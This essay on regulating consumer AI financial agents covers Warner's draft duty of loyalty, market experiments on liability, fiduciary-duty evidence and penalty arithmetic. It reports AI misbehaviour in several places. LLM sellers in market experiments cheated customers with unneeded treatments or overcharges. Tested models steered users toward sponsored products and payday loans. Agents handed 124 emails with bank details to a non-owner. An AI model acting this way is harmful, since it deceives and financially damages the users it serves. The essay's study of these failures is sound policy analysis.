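In June 2026 Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, published a draft law on consumers' AI agents. The draft, which is mainly about competition, would require online platforms with more than 50 million American customers to give users' agents access on the same terms as the users themselves. In exchange, the companies that provide the agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and the agents would have what Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), in its summary, calls a "duty of loyalty to their user".

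The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a draft from Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), explicitly covers financial accounts. An agent could not manage them in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user could ask to see. Users could not waive these protections. The draft is stricter on data than the Stanford proposal because it forbids selling data or using it for advertising or profiling, even if the user agrees.

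The draft is less clear about who owes the duty. It defines the agent as software and forbids conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent". Software gains nothing when its owner collects a commission, so a company could argue that this clause does not cover its commissions. But the draft would also require the company to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and would hold it responsible for a pattern of violations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the duties as effectively binding the companies, and a court might well agree. Still, adding a few words about benefits to the provider would remove the doubt.

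The draft also covers only agents that users authorise to deal with those very large platforms, so it would exclude an agent that worked only with a broker that had 20 million customers.

The bill also does not specify how consumers, sellers, platforms and providers should share the loss when an agent acts without authority, as Davis Wright Tremaine points out. If an agent misread an instruction and sold a client's bonds at a bad price, the bill would not determine who had to make up the difference.

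Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) shows that it went to the Commerce Committee. The Stanford brief, published in August, still calls it a discussion draft. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, and a senator would then have to reintroduce it. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* adds that the draft relied on privacy and security safeguards that did not yet exist.

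Other members of Congress want to make it easier to hold AI companies liable. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, plans a bill that would make the companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A House Democrat has drafted a bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such lawsuits are useful to victims who know that something has gone wrong, but a client whose agent chose a slightly worse fund does not know.

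### Liability in a laboratory market

In an experiment published in 2011, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested whether legal duties can protect customers who cannot judge what they buy. The 936 students who took part traded for 16 rounds in groups of four sellers and four customers. A customer had either a minor or a serious problem, with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only minor problems, while an expensive one cost 6 points and fixed both kinds. A customer whose problem was fixed received 10 points, minus the seller's price. Customers and sellers who did not trade received 1.6 points each.

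Without any rules, a seller could provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. The researchers tested four possible remedies, separately and together:

- **Liability:** the seller had to fix the problem.
- **Verifiability:** the seller could charge only for the treatment provided.
- **Reputation:** customers could recognise sellers they had used before.
- **Competition:** customers could compare four sellers' prices instead of being assigned to one seller.

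Liability worked, but verifiability on its own did almost nothing, although in theory either should have been enough. The figures for markets with competition come from a later comparison in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026). The last column shows people's gains from trading as a share of the maximum possible.

| Rules | Customers who bought | Serious problems given the cheap treatment | Share of possible gains |
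|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | 53% | Under 20% |
| Verifiability | About 50% | 60% | Under 20% |
| Liability | Over 80% | None (not allowed) | Over 80% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 13% |
| Competition and reputation | 85% | 64% | 14% |
| Competition and verifiability | 88% | 53% | 34% |
| Competition, reputation and verifiability | 93% | 36% | 46% |

Verifiability is like a pension statement, which shows a saver which fund she owns but not whether it was the one she needed. Competition brought more customers into the market, but sellers kept cheating many of them. Even with competition, reputation and verifiability together, more than a third of the customers with serious problems paid for a treatment that could not work. In the market without any rules, 27% of sellers still provided the right treatment every time.

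Liability probably worked better in the experiment than it would in practice, because the software enforced it. Sellers could not break the rule, so nobody had to discover a breach or prove it in court. Customers could also work out from their points whether the treatment had been good enough, while a pension saver may never find out whether the advice was.

Liability did not stop overcharging either, because a seller could still fix a minor problem cheaply and charge the higher price. The financial equivalent is a fund that does its job but charges far more than a similar one. A law that made companies pay only when a product failed would not apply to that fund, so a duty of loyalty has to cover price as well.

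### Language models as the experts

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* used a one-round version of this market to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. When the model played both sellers and customers and there was no liability, no sales took place. The sellers' prices were too high, and the customers expected them to cheat. The sellers usually did intend to cheat, unless their instructions told them to care about more than their own earnings.

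In another version, human sellers could let the model make their decisions. Most did, particularly when they could choose its goal. The most popular goals were to maximise the seller's own earnings and to maximise the combined earnings of seller and customer. When customers could see these goals, they favoured sellers who had chosen combined earnings, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. This improvement disappeared when the goals were hidden.

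Disclosure therefore helped these customers, although it had backfired in the coin-jar experiment. Here, disclosure told customers the model's actual goal, and they could choose among several sellers. Outside a laboratory, a company could advertise a generous goal and give its model a selfish one. A duty of loyalty would make that illegal, giving clients more reason to believe the advertisement.

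Erlei and Meub then ran 16-round markets with GPT-5.1 on both sides. They changed only a short statement of the sellers' goal. The results below are for markets with competition but no liability, verifiability or reputation.

| Goal in the seller's instructions | Serious problems given the cheap treatment | Share of possible gains | Seller's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Almost 100% | 47% | 2.0 |
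| Maximise own earnings | 100% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Fairness between seller and customer | 2% | 89% | About 0 |
| Maximise combined earnings | 6% | 87% | −0.8 |

A single sentence almost eliminated this kind of cheating. The company that runs an AI adviser writes such sentences, so there is good reason to place the duty on the company. But the sellers with considerate goals set their prices so low that they earned nothing or lost money. A real company would need a fee that covered its costs, and a duty of loyalty allows it to charge one openly.

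Customers' own AI agents did not protect them well. They mostly looked for low prices and paid little attention to whether the seller had a reason to cheat. Letting them recognise individual sellers raised the share of possible gains achieved from 47% to 78% when sellers had no stated goal, but lowered it from 50% to 19% when sellers wanted to maximise their own earnings. In one-round markets, liability again led every customer to take part, though selfish sellers still overcharged.

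These results may exaggerate how often a commercial adviser would cheat. The researchers told the models to act as participants in a game and find a strategy, which may have encouraged selfish play. Both models are also older than today's best.

### Fiduciary duty and American annuity sales

Evidence from real sales suggests that a fiduciary duty helps, but less than liability did in the laboratory. Before 2020, an American broker's duties to clients depended partly on the state. Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi used these differences in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (2019) to study deferred annuities, contracts that build up savings and can later pay an income. They found that a fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about 0.25 percentage points a year.

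If $100,000 grows at 5% a year, an extra 0.25 points adds about $13,000 over twenty years. The 0.25 points is about a quarter of the 1 point that the Council of Economic Advisers attributed to conflicts of interest, although the two figures cover different products. The researchers considered whether the duty had worked only by raising costs and driving some firms out of the market. They concluded that it had also directly limited bad advice, and that a stricter duty would improve advice further.

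A single client would need 1,600 years to detect a difference of 0.25 points with the test applied earlier to the pension saver, so clients could hardly have enforced the duty by watching their returns. More likely, firms changed what they sold because they feared lawsuits or regulators.

The US Labor Department has twice tried to extend fiduciary duties to more retirement advice. Under a test from 1975, an adviser generally owes these duties only if the advice is regular and serves as a primary basis for the client's decisions. The test can exclude a one-off recommendation to move a pension, even though that may be the most important financial advice the client ever receives. It could also exclude advice from a chatbot that the client consults only once.

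The department's 2016 rule would have covered such recommendations. It seems to have changed the market before it fully applied. Egan, Ge and Tang found in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (2022) that sales of high-cost variable annuities fell by 52% after the department proposed the rule. But a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, ruling that the department had exceeded its powers. The department issued another version in 2024, but two federal courts in Texas blocked it before it took effect, and the department dropped its appeal in 2025 under a new administration. A duty for AI companies would be safer from such challenges if Congress wrote it into law.

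### Agents shaped by several companies

Agency law assumes that one person acts for another. Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that AI agents do not fit this pattern. One company may train the model, another may host it, and a third may build the agent, which then uses tools from still more companies. Each company can introduce preferences that the user never sees. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and some promoted payday loans when instructed to.

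Suppose a client's agent chooses an expensive fund. The model may have learned from the fund's marketing, the company that built the agent may take commission, or a comparison tool may list funds that pay it above those that don't. The client would have to prove which of these caused her loss, without access to any company's records. Cheong and colleagues add that liability cannot deter software, which has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

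The Stanford proposal addresses the point about software by making companies liable, but it does not explain how liability would be divided among several companies. It may also not cover the comparison tool, because its owner neither trained the model nor offered the agent to users.

A simple solution would be to make the deployer answer to the client for everything the agent does, and let it recover from its suppliers any compensation it pays. A shop that sells a faulty kettle is in a similar position. Unlike the client, the deployer can choose its suppliers and demand records from them. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine already advises companies that buy agents to cover security, record-keeping and liability in their contracts.

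This would not help someone who runs a free, open-source agent for herself. Under Warner's draft, she would count as the agent's provider, so she would have to register with the FTC and in effect owe the duties to herself.

An agent can also serve a stranger without any company wanting it to. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that handed over 124 emails, including bank account details, after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. No company gained from this, so it is hard to call it disloyalty. A duty of care fits better, because the company should have made its agent more secure.

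### Loyal companies with mistaken agents

A duty of care is also necessary because a loyal adviser can be wrong. The Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds for themselves could have met a duty of loyalty while giving the same poor advice. An AI company could refuse all commissions and tell its model to serve the client, and the model could still recommend an unsuitable fund. In one of the suitability audits, telling models that they were fiduciaries did little to make their advice more consistent.

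The four Stanford obligations mostly concern conflicts of interest and control over the agent. Warner's draft adds a duty of care, but a court would have to decide what care means for an AI agent. Cheong and colleagues note that there is no professional standard for comparison, as there is for doctors or lawyers.

A regulator could base a standard on the tests already described, such as checking whether the agent states fees correctly. A court could then decide whether the company had run the tests and fixed the faults it found, which would be much easier than deciding, years later, whether a particular fund was right for a particular saver.

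### How large a penalty would have to be

The hardest problem is catching companies that break the duty. Genasci Smith and colleagues accept that private lawsuits would not be enough, because clients cannot see the steering and each usually loses only a little. Even a client who discovered she had lost £40 would probably not sue. If a company took £40 from each of a million clients, and one in a thousand sued and got the money back, the company would repay £40,000 and keep almost £40 million.

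A regulator can impose a larger penalty, but only when it discovers the steering. If the chance of discovery is p and the company then pays a total of F, including any money it returns, its expected profit in pounds is

40,000,000 − p × F

Steering stops being profitable once F is greater than 40,000,000 / p. If the regulator catches the company 5% of the time, the penalty must exceed £800 million, or £800 for every client from whom it gained £40. If the company only had to return its gains, steering would cost it an expected £2 million and leave an expected profit of £38 million.

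| Chance that the regulator discovers the steering | Penalty needed to make it unprofitable |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than £800 million |
| 20% | More than £200 million |
| 50% | More than £80 million |
| 80% | More than £50 million |

Schwab's settlement was $187 million, including $52 million in repaid gains. By the same calculation, a payment of that size deters a company only if it expects at least a 28% chance of being caught (52/187). Nobody knows the true chance, because nobody can count the cases regulators never find.

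The calculation leaves out the customers a company might lose after a scandal. If exposure would also cost it £300 million in lost business, a penalty of £500 million would be enough at a 5% chance of discovery. The calculation also assumes that the company weighs the odds coolly, but some managers may be more cautious and others may assume they will never be caught.

Warner's draft would allow large penalties by counting each affected user as a separate violation. The FTC can already seek just over $50,000 for each violation of this kind, so the maximum for a million users would be more than $50 billion. A court would almost certainly award far less, but £800 per client would be well below the limit for each violation.

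A small company may not be able to pay. If it has only £100 million, it cannot lose more than that, whatever the legal penalty. The threat of losing everything would deter it from making £40 million only if the chance of discovery were above 40%. For such companies, regulators have to get better at detecting the steering.

Tests may fairly easily detect steering that no single client can see. Suppose a regulator asks an agent 1,000 questions before its owner signs a commission deal with a fund, and the same questions afterwards. If the share of answers that recommend the fund rises from 10% to 14%, the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The regulator would still have to rule out other causes, such as a new version of the model or a cut in the fund's fees. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report incidents to the FTC, including unauthorised actions and financial damage.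 That would help with botched orders, but a company that profits from steering has no reason to regard it as an incident.

Very large penalties could also frighten honest companies. If a company faced an £800 million penalty for a bias towards expensive funds that its model had picked up from training data without its knowledge, it might stop the model from answering questions about pensions. The law could reserve such penalties for deliberate steering and require only compensation for honest mistakes. But then a company would be better off not looking for biases that made it money. To prevent this, the law could treat a failure to run the required tests as seriously as deliberate steering.
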